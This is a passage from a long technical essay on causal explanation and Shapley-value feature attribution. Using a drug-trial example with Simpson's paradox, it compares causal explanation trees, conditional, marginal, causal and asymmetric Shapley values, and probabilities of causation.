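I(x → e) = log₂ [p(e | do(x)) / p*(e)]

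In this network, half of all people smoke. The probability of shortness of breath is 55% if we make someone smoke and 32% if we stop them, an average of 44%. The flow from smoking is therefore 0.34 bits, compared with 0.28 bits from bronchitis.

If we fix bronchitis, the flow from smoking to shortness of breath depends on the value we choose. With bronchitis present, 81% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers are short of breath, and the flow falls to 0.008 bits. With bronchitis absent, 17% of smokers and 11% of non-smokers are short of breath, and the flow is still 0.25 bits because smoking can act through lung cancer. If we also fix lung cancer, both of smoking's paths are blocked and the flow is zero.

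Scoring observed variables in this way has two odd consequences. First, the branch for smoking has a label of exactly zero, because the label's baseline already takes into account that the patient smokes. Smoking's contribution affects only its position in the tree. Second, observed and unobserved variables are scored on different scales, since the flow from an unobserved variable is an average over its values. Suppose a recovered patient's file shows that they did not take the drug. The flow from that fact is log₂(0.50/0.45), or 0.15 bits, while the flow from sex is 0.12 bits. The drug then goes at the top of the tree, although sex has 12 times the drug's flow when neither is known. If the file shows that the patient took the drug, the flow is −0.17 bits, and the tree correctly leaves the drug out.

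### Ties between explanations

The third test case, the Academe network, concerns why a student failed a course. The explanatory variables are the student's theory, practical work, extra activities and a catch-all for other factors. The flow is 0.25 bits from theory and 0.11 bits from practical work, so the tree puts theory first. It then adds practical work on the branches for good and average theory. Nielsen and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the explanations that Flores's tree and the generalized Bayes factor rank highest leave out practical work, although bad practical work is just as damaging.

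Yuan and colleagues found that three explanations tie for first in this tree: bad theory, average theory with bad practical work, and good theory with bad practical work. In each case the student fails 89% of the time, which gives a label of +0.91. The label does not reflect how common a combination is. Bad theory is five times as common as good theory with bad practical work, so most people would probably mention it first.

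The tie also depends on the threshold of 0.01. After bad theory, the flow from extra activities is 0.00999 bits, just below the threshold, so the branch stops. With a threshold of zero, the branch would continue to "bad theory, no extra activities, other factors against the student", under which failure is certain and the label is +1.08. Only 4% of students fit that description. The label has no penalty for length or rarity, so longer explanations usually get the highest labels when the threshold is low.

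When causes guarantee their effects, many explanations can tie for best. Pacer and colleagues scored explanations for a current in a circuit of four gates and found that 38 tied for first, because each was enough to let the current through. In the hiking example, when the model lists 100 trails separately and Mr Smith dies, the best explanation is that he was unhealthy and took a particular trail, and this explanation is equally good for all 100 trails. The tree still gives the same kind of explanation however finely the model divides the trails, whereas the most probable explanation can change from one kind to another.

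### The tree when the third variable is blood pressure

If the third variable is blood pressure instead of sex, the counts stay the same, but giving the drug raises the recovery rate from 40% to 50%. An explanation of a patient's recovery should then attribute it partly to the drug.

The flow to recovery is 0.148 bits from blood pressure and 0.009 bits from the drug, so blood pressure goes at the top of the tree. The flow from the drug to recovery is then 0.004 bits when we set blood pressure to healthy and 0.029 bits when we set it to high.

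| | Third variable is sex | Third variable is blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of giving the drug | −10 points | +10 points |
| Labels on the first split | +0.47 and −0.71 | +0.53 and −0.85 |
| Man or healthy, no drug | +0.64 | +0.64 |
| Man or healthy, took the drug | +0.42 | +0.42 |
| Woman or high, no drug | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Woman or high, took the drug | −1.17 | −1.17 |

The trees differ at the first split, but their four leaves have the same labels. The drug looks harmful on both branches of both trees, although it helps in one of the trials.

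The labels match because each leaf sets every direct cause of recovery, so the probability of recovery is the one in the table for that combination of causes, whatever the arrows between them. Comparing two neighbouring leaves therefore gives the drug's direct effect, which is −10 points in both trials. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) calls this the controlled direct effect, the difference in outcome between two interventions that set the treatment to different values and the mediator to the same value. When the third variable is sex, the direct effect is also the total effect. When it is blood pressure, the drug helps by getting patients onto the healthy branch, and the tree shows that benefit entirely as an effect of blood pressure.

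The reason is the order in which the algorithm picks variables. If we had put the drug at the top, the labels would have been the total effects, +0.15 for "took the drug" and −0.17 for "no drug". The leaves would have been the same, because the order doesn't change which variables end up fixed. But the algorithm always starts with the variable that has the largest flow, which here is the mediator.

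The problem is even worse for a drug without the direct harm. Suppose that, with or without the drug, 65% of patients with healthy blood pressure recover and 25% of those with high blood pressure do. The drug makes healthy blood pressure more common, as before, and so raises recovery from 35% to 55%. The tree again starts with blood pressure. After that, the drug has no flow, so the tree omits a treatment that raises recovery by 20 points.

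"Her blood pressure was healthy" is a good explanation of why a patient recovered, but a doctor can't tell from it what to prescribe. Nielsen and colleagues recommend causal explanations partly because users can infer from them what to do. A user who inferred a treatment rule from this tree would withhold a useful drug.

### Adding one variable at a time

Yuan and colleagues are right in principle that the tree can miss causes that work only in combination. If an outcome is the exclusive-or of two fair coins, the flow from each coin alone to the outcome is zero, so neither coin is added to the tree, even though the two together determine the outcome.

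Their own evidence for the weakness is less convincing. They report that in their four-gate circuit the causal tree starts with A, adds C where A works, and so never includes the pair B and C. But if A works, current can flow only if B is faulty. On the probabilities they give, the flow from B at that point is 3.3 bits, against 0.9 from C. The printed rule would therefore add B and then C, which gives the pair they say the tree leaves out.

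The same thing happens in their second circuit, where two inverters feed an OR gate and each component is as likely to be faulty as not. The output should be high but is low, so either the OR gate or both inverters must be faulty. They report that the tree branched on only one of the inverters. By the formula, the flow is 0.28 bits from the OR gate and 0.03 bits from each inverter. The tree should therefore branch on the OR gate first, and would then also find the two faulty inverters. Their program probably computed something slightly different.

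Even then, the tree for the first circuit would include its pair only within the longer explanation "A works, B and C are faulty", because every explanation starts at the top of the tree.

### When an observation is an effect of the cause

The algorithm intervenes on the variables it has already chosen for the tree, but it only conditions on observations. This matters when an observation is itself an effect of a possible cause. Suppose the third variable is blood pressure and the patient's file shows it was healthy. To score the drug, the algorithm uses P(recovery | do(drug), healthy), which is 60%, and P(recovery | do(no drug), healthy), which is 70%.

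Pearl (2015), in *Conditioning on Post-treatment Variables*, explains what such an expression means. We give the whole population the drug, pick out those who then have healthy blood pressure, and see how many of them recover. Without the drug, we would pick out different people, since 60 of the 80 patients would have healthy blood pressure if everyone took the drug, but only 20 would if nobody did.

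However, people usually want to know what would have happened to the patients who actually have healthy blood pressure if their treatment had been different. In Pearl's example, education raises skill, and skill raises salary. If only skill affects salary, then among people who end up equally skilled, those we sent to school earn no more than those we didn't. But people at a given skill level who had no schooling would have earned more if they had gone to school, because they would also have been more skilled.

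The two questions have opposite answers for the drug. Forty patients have healthy blood pressure, 30 of them on the drug. Assume that the drug never makes anyone's blood pressure worse, and that patients whose blood pressure responds to it are otherwise like the rest. Then 10 of the 30 would have had healthy blood pressure anyway, and the other 20 have it because of the drug. Without the drug, 7 of the 10 and 6 of the 20 would have recovered, for a total of 13 instead of the actual 18. Of the 10 untreated patients, 7 recovered, and 6 would have recovered on the drug. So 24 of the 40 patients would recover if all of them took the drug, and 20 if none did. The drug raises their recovery rate by 10 percentage points, while the tree's figures show it lowering the rate by 10.

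Pearl defends such expressions as valid probabilities and useful steps in a calculation, but says he has not seen anyone pose one as a research question in its own right. Nielsen and colleagues' algorithm uses one in this way whenever an observation lies downstream of a candidate cause. The simplest remedy is to leave out such observations when scoring that cause, but this ignores something we know about the patient.

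Hidden variables can make these expressions impossible to calculate. In the example where trust in medicine and physical strength both lead to check-ups, conditioning on the check-up opens a back-door path between the drug and recovery. If nobody recorded trust or strength, the data don't determine P(recovery | do(drug), check-up), although they determine the drug's effect on patients in general.

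### Hidden causes and incomplete graphs

Nielsen and colleagues assume that we know the direction of every arrow, that no two variables have a hidden common cause, and that influences along different paths never cancel exactly. The first two assumptions are demanding. The researchers concede that programs that learn graphs from data often leave some arrows without a direction, and that an expert may have to supply the missing directions.

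If the trial had not recorded sex and we drew a graph with a single arrow from the drug to recovery, the tree would label "took the drug" +0.15 and "no drug" −0.17. A causal method with the wrong graph is wrong in the same way as the evidential methods, and it may be more misleading because its output is presented as describing interventions. If we instead allow for any hidden common cause, P(recovery | do(drug)) lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and the label for the drug could be anything from −0.85 to +0.74.

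They reply that the approach works with any causal model that can predict the effects of interventions. So the graph can include hidden causes, provided that we can still compute the effects of the interventions we need. But the tree needs many of these effects, one for each combination of settings along each branch, and the calculation stops if even one can't be computed.

The assumption about cancelling matters less than it seems. In the earlier example where the drug's benefit and harm cancelled, the drug would still enter the tree below blood pressure, where it would look bad even though it makes no difference overall.

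### Can one intervene on sex?

The best explanation in the drug trial is "man, no drug", and by Nielsen and colleagues' own standard this should mean that manually setting both factors would favour recovery. A doctor can withhold a drug but can't make a patient a man. Many statisticians would deny that sex is a cause at all. They would call it an attribute, a fixed feature that we can use to divide patients into groups. The usual slogan for this view, "no causation without manipulation", comes from a 1986 paper by the statistician Paul Holland. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) traces the idea to an influential 1979 text on experimental design by Cook and Campbell.

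Economists have often dealt with the difficulty by studying a related factor that they can manipulate. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) gives the example of Bertrand and Mullainathan, who changed the names on otherwise similar job applications to see how the perception of race affects employers. The effect of a perceived trait is well defined, but it can't help with the drug trial, since nobody thinks perceptions of their sex made the women recover less often.

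Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, rejects the slogan. He holds that a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it, as height and hormones respond to sex. For him, do(x) describes a minimal change made by nature, which changes only x and whatever responds to it, and nobody has to be able to carry it out. He points out that we can't change the pressure of a gas without changing its volume, temperature or amount, yet nobody objects to saying that tyre pressure affects how bumpy a ride is.

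Pearl is responding to Hernán and Taubman, who argue that obesity's effect on mortality is undefined because losing weight through diet and losing it through exercise may have different results. He answers that the same reasoning would deny any effect to blood pressure, which doctors routinely measure because they think it has effects. He also argues that knowing the effect of something we can't set directly helps us judge the things we can. For example, if smoking had no effect on cancer, we would know without further study that taxing cigarettes would not reduce cancer.

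Other writers take positions in between. According to *Gender disparities in rehospitalisations after coronary artery bypass grafting* (2024), VanderWeele and Hernán suggested imagining a function, like a law of nature, that gives the outcome for every combination of inputs, so that we can change the input for gender while holding the others constant. Glymour and Glymour argued that sex and race can be causes even if no manipulation corresponds to them. The 2024 study avoids the question by examining how much of the difference between men and women would remain after changing a factor that doctors can modify.

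It may also be impossible to set a trait without setting the things that make it up. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) compares this to colour, since we can't turn a red object blue without turning it some particular shade of blue. A graph with separate variables for sex, hormone levels and body size could have the same problem. The drug trial's graph avoids it by using one variable for all of these, but this leaves open what exactly causes the 35-point gap in recovery between men and women.

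The dispute over whether sex is a cause does not change the numbers in the tree for the drug trial, because setting sex gives the same probabilities as observing it. Anyone who doubts that sex is a cause can read the first split as sorting the patients by sex, and only the second as an intervention.

That reading isn't possible when blood pressure is at the top of the tree. Among patients who have healthy blood pressure, 62.5% recover, but if we set everyone's blood pressure to healthy, 65% would, because setting it doesn't make patients more likely to have taken the harmful drug. The 65% figure also assumes we can improve blood pressure without the drug. If the drug is the only way, a patient whose blood pressure we improve recovers 60% of the time, and no real treatment matches the tree's first branch. Hernán and Taubman's worry seems stronger here than for sex, since a doctor might try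 to act on the explanation.

Someone who wants advice about treatment can avoid both problems by restricting the algorithm's list of explanatory variables to the drug. The other variables stay in the graph, so the calculation still adjusts for sex when it should. For the original trial, the resulting tree has two branches, "no drug" at +0.15 and "took the drug" at −0.17. If the third variable is blood pressure instead of sex, "took the drug" is at +0.15 and "no drug" is at −0.17.

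## Dividing the credit between sex and the drug

A causal explanation tree adds variables in a single order, and the order affects how much credit each one gets. A man who took the drug has a 60% chance of recovery, against 45% for the average patient, so there are 15 percentage points to explain. If we set his sex first and then his treatment, as the tree does, his chance rises from 45% to 62.5% and then falls to 60%, so sex gets +17.5 points and the drug −2.5. If we set his treatment first, his chance falls to 40% and then rises to 60%, so the drug gets −5 points and sex +20.

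The Shapley value avoids choosing an order by averaging over all of them. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 for a problem in game theory, how to share a team's earnings among its players. A player's share is the amount by which the earnings change when that player joins, averaged over every order in which the team could assemble. In an explanation, the variables are the players, and they share out the 15 points:

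φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the share of the credit given to variable i, n is the number of variables, and the sum runs over every set S of variables that leaves out i. The value function v(S) gives the patient's chance of recovery when we consider only the variables in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the members of S, and no others, come before i. With two variables there are two orders, and each has a weight of one half.

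Shapley's formula is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the whole difference. A variable that never changes v gets nothing. Two variables that always change v by the same amount get equal shares. If we add two value functions, each variable's share for the combined function equals its shares for the two added together.

These conditions don't specify which value function v to use. We can account for the drug by learning that the patient took it or by giving it to him, and the two lead to different shares. In their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that the value function is often the most consequential choice.

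### Four ways to share 15 points

In the conditional version, v(S) is the ordinary conditional probability of recovery given the inputs in S. In the causal version, it is the probability of recovery after an intervention on the causal graph sets those inputs. The marginal version treats the four recovery rates in the table as a function of sex and treatment. It fixes the inputs in S and draws the others independently of them, so half the patients are men even when we fix treatment, and half take the drug even when we fix sex.

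| What we take into account | Conditional | Causal | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| He took the drug | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| He is a man | 62.5% | 62.5% | 65% |
| Both | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In the conditional version, the drug adds 5 points if it is counted before sex and subtracts 2.5 if it is counted after, an average of +1.25. In the causal version, it subtracts 5 if counted before sex and 2.5 if counted after, an average of −3.75. In the marginal version, it subtracts 5 in either order.

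The asymmetric version uses the conditional column but counts only the orders in which known causes come before their effects. To allow this, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, drop the condition that variables with the same influence on v get equal shares. Sex influences who takes the drug, so only the order with sex first counts, and the drug gets −2.5.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the causal version, also splits each share into a direct and an indirect part. When we fix another variable, the direct part is the change in recovery if the variables we haven't fixed kept the same distribution. The indirect part is the further change caused by the shift in that distribution.

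| Version | Drug | Direct + indirect | Sex | Direct + indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | +1.25 | −3.75 + 5 | +13.75 | 15 − 1.25 |
| Causal | −3.75 | −3.75 + 0 | +18.75 | 20 − 1.25 |
| Marginal | −5 | −5 + 0 | +20 | 20 + 0 |
| Asymmetric | −2.5 | −2.5 + 0 | +17.5 | 20 − 2.5 |

The conditional version credits the drug with 5 more points than the causal version does, and sex with 5 fewer. Learning that a patient took the drug raises the chance that he is a man from 50% to 75%, which raises his expected recovery rate by 10 points. This happens only in the order where the drug comes before sex, one of two orders, so the drug is credited with half of the 10 points. They come from the back-door path between the drug and recovery through sex, which adjustment would block. The causal version leaves them out because giving someone the drug tells us nothing about their sex.

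The causal and marginal versions differ because of the path sex → drug → recovery. Setting a patient's sex to "man" raises his chance of taking the drug from 50% to 75%, which lowers his chance of recovery by 2.5 points, to 62.5%. The causal version therefore attributes some of the drug's harm to sex. Giving him the drug then lowers his chance of recovery by only another 2.5 points, because the 62.5% already includes three-quarters of the drug's harm. The marginal version removes this path by keeping the chance of treatment at 50%, so it attributes all of the drug's harm to the drug. The asymmetric version always sets sex first, so it attributes the full 2.5 points to sex.

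The drug lowers any man's chance of recovery by 10 points, but no patient's share for the drug is −10. Each share is measured against the average patient, who has a 50% chance of being on the drug. The difference between a treated patient's share and an untreated patient's share is 10 points.

| Share for the treatment, in points | Man, took the drug | Man, no drug | Woman, took the drug | Woman, no drug |
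|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | +1.25 | +1.25 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Causal | −3.75 | +6.25 | −6.25 | +3.75 |
| Marginal | −5 | +5 | −5 | +5 |
| Asymmetric | −2.5 | +7.5 | −7.5 | +2.5 |

In every version except the conditional one, the gap between taking and not taking the drug is 10 points for both sexes. The conditional version assigns +1.25 to a man's treatment and −1.25 to a woman's, whether or not the patient took the drug. It gives equal weight to the 10-point advantage of treated patients in the pooled data and the 10-point harm within each sex, so the two cancel and the "drug" entry depends only on the patient's sex.

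### The same counts on other graphs

If we keep the same counts but replace sex with blood pressure, as before, the drug raises recovery by 10 points overall. Suppose instead that the third variable is whether the patient exercises. Wealth, a hidden variable, makes patients more likely both to exercise and to take the drug, but has no other influence on recovery. Intervening on either exercise or drug use then doesn't change the other, and the drug lowers recovery by 10 points, as it did with sex.

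The table gives the drug's share for a treated patient in the better-off group (a man, someone with healthy blood pressure, or someone who exercises).

| Version | Sex → drug | Drug → blood pressure | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | +1.25 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| Causal | −3.75 | 0 | −5 |
| Marginal | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Asymmetric | −2.5 | +5 | +1.25 |

Only the causal and asymmetric versions depend on the graph. Heskes and colleagues make a similar comparison with two correlated variables and a formula that ignores one of them. They object that the asymmetric version treats a hidden common cause the same as mutual influence between the variables. Neither variable comes first, so the asymmetric version uses the ordinary conditional average and gives credit to the drug. The causal version handles this case correctly.

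The symmetric version does less well with blood pressure. For treated patients, the drug's direct part is −5 and its indirect part is +5, so its share is zero. The drug's benefit through blood pressure is 10 points relative to the average patient, but it counts only in the order where the drug comes first. In the other order, blood pressure gets the credit. The drug's share is also zero for untreated patients, so someone who looked only at the totals would conclude that taking the drug makes no difference, even though it raises recovery from 40% to 50%. The asymmetric version does show the benefit. Heskes and colleagues allow that people may prefer it when events follow one another in time, since there is some evidence that people give most of the credit to the root cause.

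Adding an arrow can change the asymmetric version's answer even when the arrow has no strength. Suppose an outcome is the exclusive-or of two independent fair coins, and it equals 1. With no arrow between the coins, each gets a quarter, which is half the difference between 1 and the average of one half. If we add an arrow from the first coin to the second, the asymmetric version gives the first coin nothing and the second one half, although the probabilities haven't changed. Heskes and colleagues criticize the asymmetric version for this sensitivity to a misspecified graph.

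In the drug trial, the marginal version happens to give the same credit in either order because the drug lowers recovery by the same 10 points for men and women. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026), which recommends asymmetric Shapley values for gene data, claims more generally that treating the variables as independent makes the ordered and unordered marginal versions identical. The two coins are a counterexample, since they are independent and the order still matters.

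### True to the model or true to the data

Most of this literature is about explaining why a statistical model, given facts about a person, predicted a particular number. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is the best-known method that does this with Shapley values. They defined it with conditional probabilities, but because these are hard to estimate, they used the marginal version as an approximation.

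Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation is itself the right definition. They distinguish facts about a person from inputs to a program. Suppose a hospital has a program with one box for sex and one for treatment that returns the matching recovery rate from the four. Typing "man" in the first box doesn't change the second. The inputs do not influence one another, whatever the causal relations among patients, so intervening on them gives the marginal version.

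They object to the conditional version mainly because it credits inputs the program never uses. In their example, two variables always have the same value, and the program returns the first and ignores the second. The conditional version splits the credit equally between them. It also credits the drug in the trial if the drug does nothing, so that 65% of men and 25% of women recover whether or not they take it. A man on the drug is then 20 points above average, and the conditional version gives 5 of those points to the drug, while the other three versions give it none.

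Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models and found much larger errors for the conditional version. But they took the correct share to be a variable's coefficient times its distance from its mean, which is exactly what the marginal version computes for a linear model, so the experiments were almost certain to favor the marginal version. The argument about the boxes is stronger and doesn't depend on these experiments.

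The argument works only if we want to explain the program. Heskes and colleagues fitted a model to bike rentals in Washington, D.C., and compared two days in 2012, October 10 and December 3. Both were about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal version gives almost the same explanation for both days, based on temperature, although 13°C is cold for October and warm for December. The asymmetric version mostly credits the season, and the causal version divides the credit between season and temperature.

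The marginal version gives no credit to a cause that acts only through other variables. In *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) invent an example in which age affects education and seniority, and only these two affect salary. Being older raises the chance of a high salary from 29% to 69% in this example, but the marginal share of age is zero for every employee.

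Frye and colleagues raise a different objection, that varying the inputs independently creates people who can't exist. In census data, it can combine "never married" with "husband", and a model's output is unpredictable for cases so unlike the data it was fitted to. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adds that the value function may then be undefined. The problem doesn't arise in the drug trial, because all four combinations of sex and treatment occur there. If no woman had taken the drug, the problem would arise, but the causal version would be undefined too.

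Frye and colleagues explained a model that predicts from the census whether someone earns over $50,000. Sex had a fairly small share of the credit in the conditional version. It had the largest share in the asymmetric version because it influences marital status, occupation and working hours. Frye and colleagues also allow effects to be placed before causes, for people who prefer explanations that emphasize immediate causes. In the trial, that order would give the drug +5 and sex +10, which repeats the misleading pooled comparison.

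Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the marginal version is right for learning about a model and the conditional version for learning about the world. To test the marginal version, they fitted a model of loan defaults and let each applicant change the factors with the highest shares to average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when the marginal version chose the factors. To test the conditional version, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Ranking the genes by conditional shares found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal shares.

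The loan result is convincing, since the applicants needed to change the model's output. The gene result is harder to generalise. The fitting method tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, so spreading credit around the group recovers genes that were wrongly dropped. A model fitted by a method that keeps correlated genes together also spread the credit better, without any conditional probabilities. In the drug trial, being true to the data in this sense means giving a harmful drug a credit of +1.25. The conditional version reflects the associations in the data, which may or may not be what someone asking about the world wants to know.

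The conditional version can help detect indirect reliance. Chen and colleagues fitted a model of mortality that didn't use body mass index, but the conditional version still gave body mass index some credit because it is correlated with variables the model did use. That credit is an error if we are asking what the model computes, but if we suspect a lender of discriminating by proxy, similar credit is a reason to look further. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "indirect influence" debate and finds serious problems on both sides. Conditioning requires a further model of how the variables are related, and intervening on the inputs takes the model outside the data it was fitted to.

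Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, drop the program altogether. Their outcomes come from nature, as when a streaming company wants to know what keeps its customers, and nobody can type in new inputs and read off the result. They use the same formula as the causal version, under the name do-Shapley, and prove that only this formula meets four requirements:

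- The shares add up to the effect of setting all the variables.
- A variable gets zero if setting it never changes the outcome, whatever else we set.
- Variables with the same effects get the same share.
- The shares of any group add up to approximately the effect of setting that group, in a weighted least-squares sense.

The second requirement rules out the conditional version because it gives credit to a useless drug. Janzing and Blöbaum are co-authors here too, which is consistent because the marginal version is for causal questions about a program, while do-Shapley is for causal questions about patients or customers. The two methods give the same result when the variables don't influence one another, as in the exercise example.

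This seems to be the right way to decide how to divide the credit in the drug trial. The trial has no program to explain, and we want to know about the patients, so the choice is between the causal and asymmetric versions. That choice depends on whether we should attribute to sex the harm that men suffer by choosing the drug more often.

### Where the dispute stands

Researchers still don't agree on a default. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal version as dominant in recent work and the most common software. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), from the same month, calls the conditional version standard and leaves out the marginal one. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program,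 default to the marginal version, while other packages specialise in conditional estimates. Two analysts could therefore report SHAP values of −5 and +1.25 for the drug for the same man.

The vocabulary makes this worse, because programmers often call the marginal version "interventional", after Janzing and colleagues' argument, even though it ignores every causal relation among the patients. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading shares as causal effects without the assumptions that would justify it, and ask researchers to report which value function they used. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) is more critical, and constructs small models for which SHAP scores mislead about which inputs matter.

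Some researchers are still proposing new versions. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Glucose is a collider, because both diabetes and breakfast raise it. Among patients with the same high reading, those who ate a lot are less likely to have diabetes, so the conditional version makes a big breakfast look protective. Breakfast and glucose both have a do-Shapley value of zero, since neither causes diabetes, but a doctor does want to know that the glucose reading matters. Martin and Haufe therefore observe the variable they are scoring and intervene on all the others, so that breakfast gets zero and glucose still gets credit.

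This method removes the false association from conditioning on a collider, but not confounding. For the man on the drug, it gives the drug +1.25 points, the same as the conditional version, because when no other variable is set, observing that someone takes the drug is still evidence about their sex. It gives sex +18.75, so the two shares add up to 20 points when there are only 15 to explain.

The causal version can take a lot of computation, because it needs a separate causal effect for every set of variables, and 20 variables have over a million sets. Parafita and colleagues reduce the work by fitting one causal model from which they can calculate all the effects, and by skipping variables whose influence is already blocked. In their tests on graphs with few arrows, skipping these variables removed up to 90% of the sets. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) groups the sets in a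 related way.

### Explaining a chance and explaining a recovery

Every division so far explains why a man on the drug has a 60% chance of recovery, but not why a particular man recovered. Of the 30 men who took the drug, 18 recovered and 12 did not, yet each division gives all 30 the same shares.

Parafita and colleagues point out that do-Shapley values add up to the expected outcome minus the average, and that this rarely equals the actual outcome minus the average. For a man who recovered, the actual outcome counts as 100%, which is 55 points above the 45% average. Sex and the drug account for 15 of those points and leave 40 unexplained. For a man who didn't recover, the actual outcome counts as 0%, which is 45 points below the average. Sex and the drug still contribute +15, so the unexplained remainder is −60.

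They show that if everything the graph leaves out simply adds to the outcome, we can credit the remainder to noise as a separate share. In the bike rental data, noise had the second-largest share, after the hour of the day. They find its role less clear for outcomes that either happen or don't, such as recovery, and there a patient learns very little from the label "noise". They say that explaining one particular outcome would require a value function based on what would have happened to that same case under other settings, which they leave to future work.

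## Explaining one patient's recovery

Suppose a patient took the drug and recovered, and nobody recorded the patient's sex. The scores so far describe what tends to produce recovery, not whether this patient recovered because of the drug or despite it. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts general claims such as "Drowsy driving causes crashes" with claims about particular events, such as "The drought caused the famine". Rubinstein, Cuellar and Malinsky (2024), in *Mediated probabilities of causation*, discuss people who develop cancer after exposure to a herbicide. We can learn from the herbicide's average effect whether it is harmful in general, but not how likely it is to have caused one person's cancer, which might have come from smoking.

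For the patient in the trial, we need to know what would have happened to the same person without the drug. P(recovery | no drug) is 40%, but it describes 40 other people, most of them women. P(recovery | do(no drug)) is 50%, but it describes all 80 patients and leaves out the fact that this one recovered on the drug. That fact could matter, since a person who recovers on a harmful drug might well have recovered without it. Adding this recovery to the condition doesn't help, because P(recovery | do(no drug), recovery) describes only people who recover without the drug, so it is 1.

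To explain one patient's recovery, we need to compare what happened with the drug to what would have happened without it. Pearl's *Probabilities of causation* defines the probability of necessity as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. *Causes of effects* (2021) points out that such probabilities are harder to estimate than average effects, because we never see the same person's response both with and without the treatment, and that the data usually don't determine them.

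### Three steps

Pearl evaluates a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened, in three steps that require a more detailed model than a Bayesian network. In the models of *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2014), an equation gives each variable's value from its direct causes and from background factors outside the graph. A complete setting of the background factors, called a context, determines everything else. Probability comes in only because we don't know the context. A 60% recovery rate among treated men then means that 60% of men have background factors that let them recover on the drug.

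We can sort the trial's patients into four types by how they would respond. The two models below both give the recovery rates in the original table.

| Type of patient | Men, if the drug never helps | Men, if it helps as many as possible | Women, if the drug never helps | Women, if it helps as many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 60% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Recovers only with the drug | 0% | 30% | 0% | 20% |
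| Recovers only without it | 10% | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| Doesn't recover either way | 30% | 0% | 70% | 50% |

1. **Update on the facts.** The patient took the drug and recovered, so we can rule out the types in the last two rows. Eighteen of the 20 patients who recovered on the drug were men, so there is a 90% chance that this patient is a man.
2. **Change the cause.** We replace the equation for treatment with "no drug", and leave the patient's sex and type as they are.
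3. **Predict.** A patient who recovers either way still recovers. A patient who recovers only with the drug does not.

If the drug never helps, the patient would certainly have recovered without it, and the probability of necessity is 0. If it helps as many people as possible, a man who recovered on it had a 50% chance of needing it, and a woman certainly needed it. Since 90% of the treated patients who recovered are men, the probability of necessity is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. If we did not first take into account that this patient took the drug and recovered, we would have only the 50% recovery rate for everyone.

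### Bounds on the answer

The two models give the lowest and highest possible values. We assume, as before, that sex is the only common cause of treatment and recovery, so untreated men show how treated men would have done without the drug. Of the 30 treated men, 21 would have recovered without the drug and nine would not. Eighteen recovered with it. The nine could all be among those 18, or they could all be among the 12 who stayed ill, so the share of recovered men who needed the drug is between 0 and 0.5. Of the ten treated women, seven would not have recovered without the drug, and two recovered with it. Both, one or neither of the two could be among the seven, so the share of recovered women who needed the drug is between 0 and 1. The drug therefore cured between none and 11 of the 20 patients who recovered on it, which puts the probability of necessity between 0 and 0.55.

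A drug that lowers the recovery rate of both sexes may still have cured this patient, and we cannot tell from the table whether it did. Neither more patients nor a randomized trial would help, since a trial would only give us the same four recovery rates. In each sex, the share of patients the drug harms must be ten percentage points larger than the share it helps, but it could help nobody and harm 10%, or help 25% and harm 35%.

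*Probabilities of causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) shows how to find such bounds from experiments, observational data, or both. Suppose we had the trial's counts without the patients' sex, plus a randomized trial showing that 50% recover without the drug. Then 40 of the 80 patients would recover without it. Sixteen of these are the untreated patients who recovered, so the other 24 are among the treated, and the remaining 16 treated patients would have stayed ill. The upper bound is therefore 16 of the 20 treated patients who recovered, or 0.8. Recording sex lowers the bound to 0.55. Mueller (2021) uses a causal model and further facts about the patients to look for narrower bounds in this way, because the bounds are often too loose to be informative and the assumptions needed for an exact answer are often too strong to defend.

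The table rules out the usual assumption that the drug never harms anyone, since at least a tenth of men and a tenth of women would recover only without it. The opposite assumption, that the drug never helps anyone, fits the table, but it has to be justified by knowledge of how the drug works. Under that assumption, the probability that a treated patient who recovered would not have recovered without the drug is 0. If instead, among patients of the same sex, the response with the drug were independent of the response without it, that probability would be 0.3 for a man and 0.7 for a woman, or 0.34 overall.

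Whether the drug explains a patient's recovery also depends on the causal graph. When the third variable is blood pressure, 16 of the 40 treated patients would have recovered without the drug, and 20 recovered with it, so the drug cured at least four of them.

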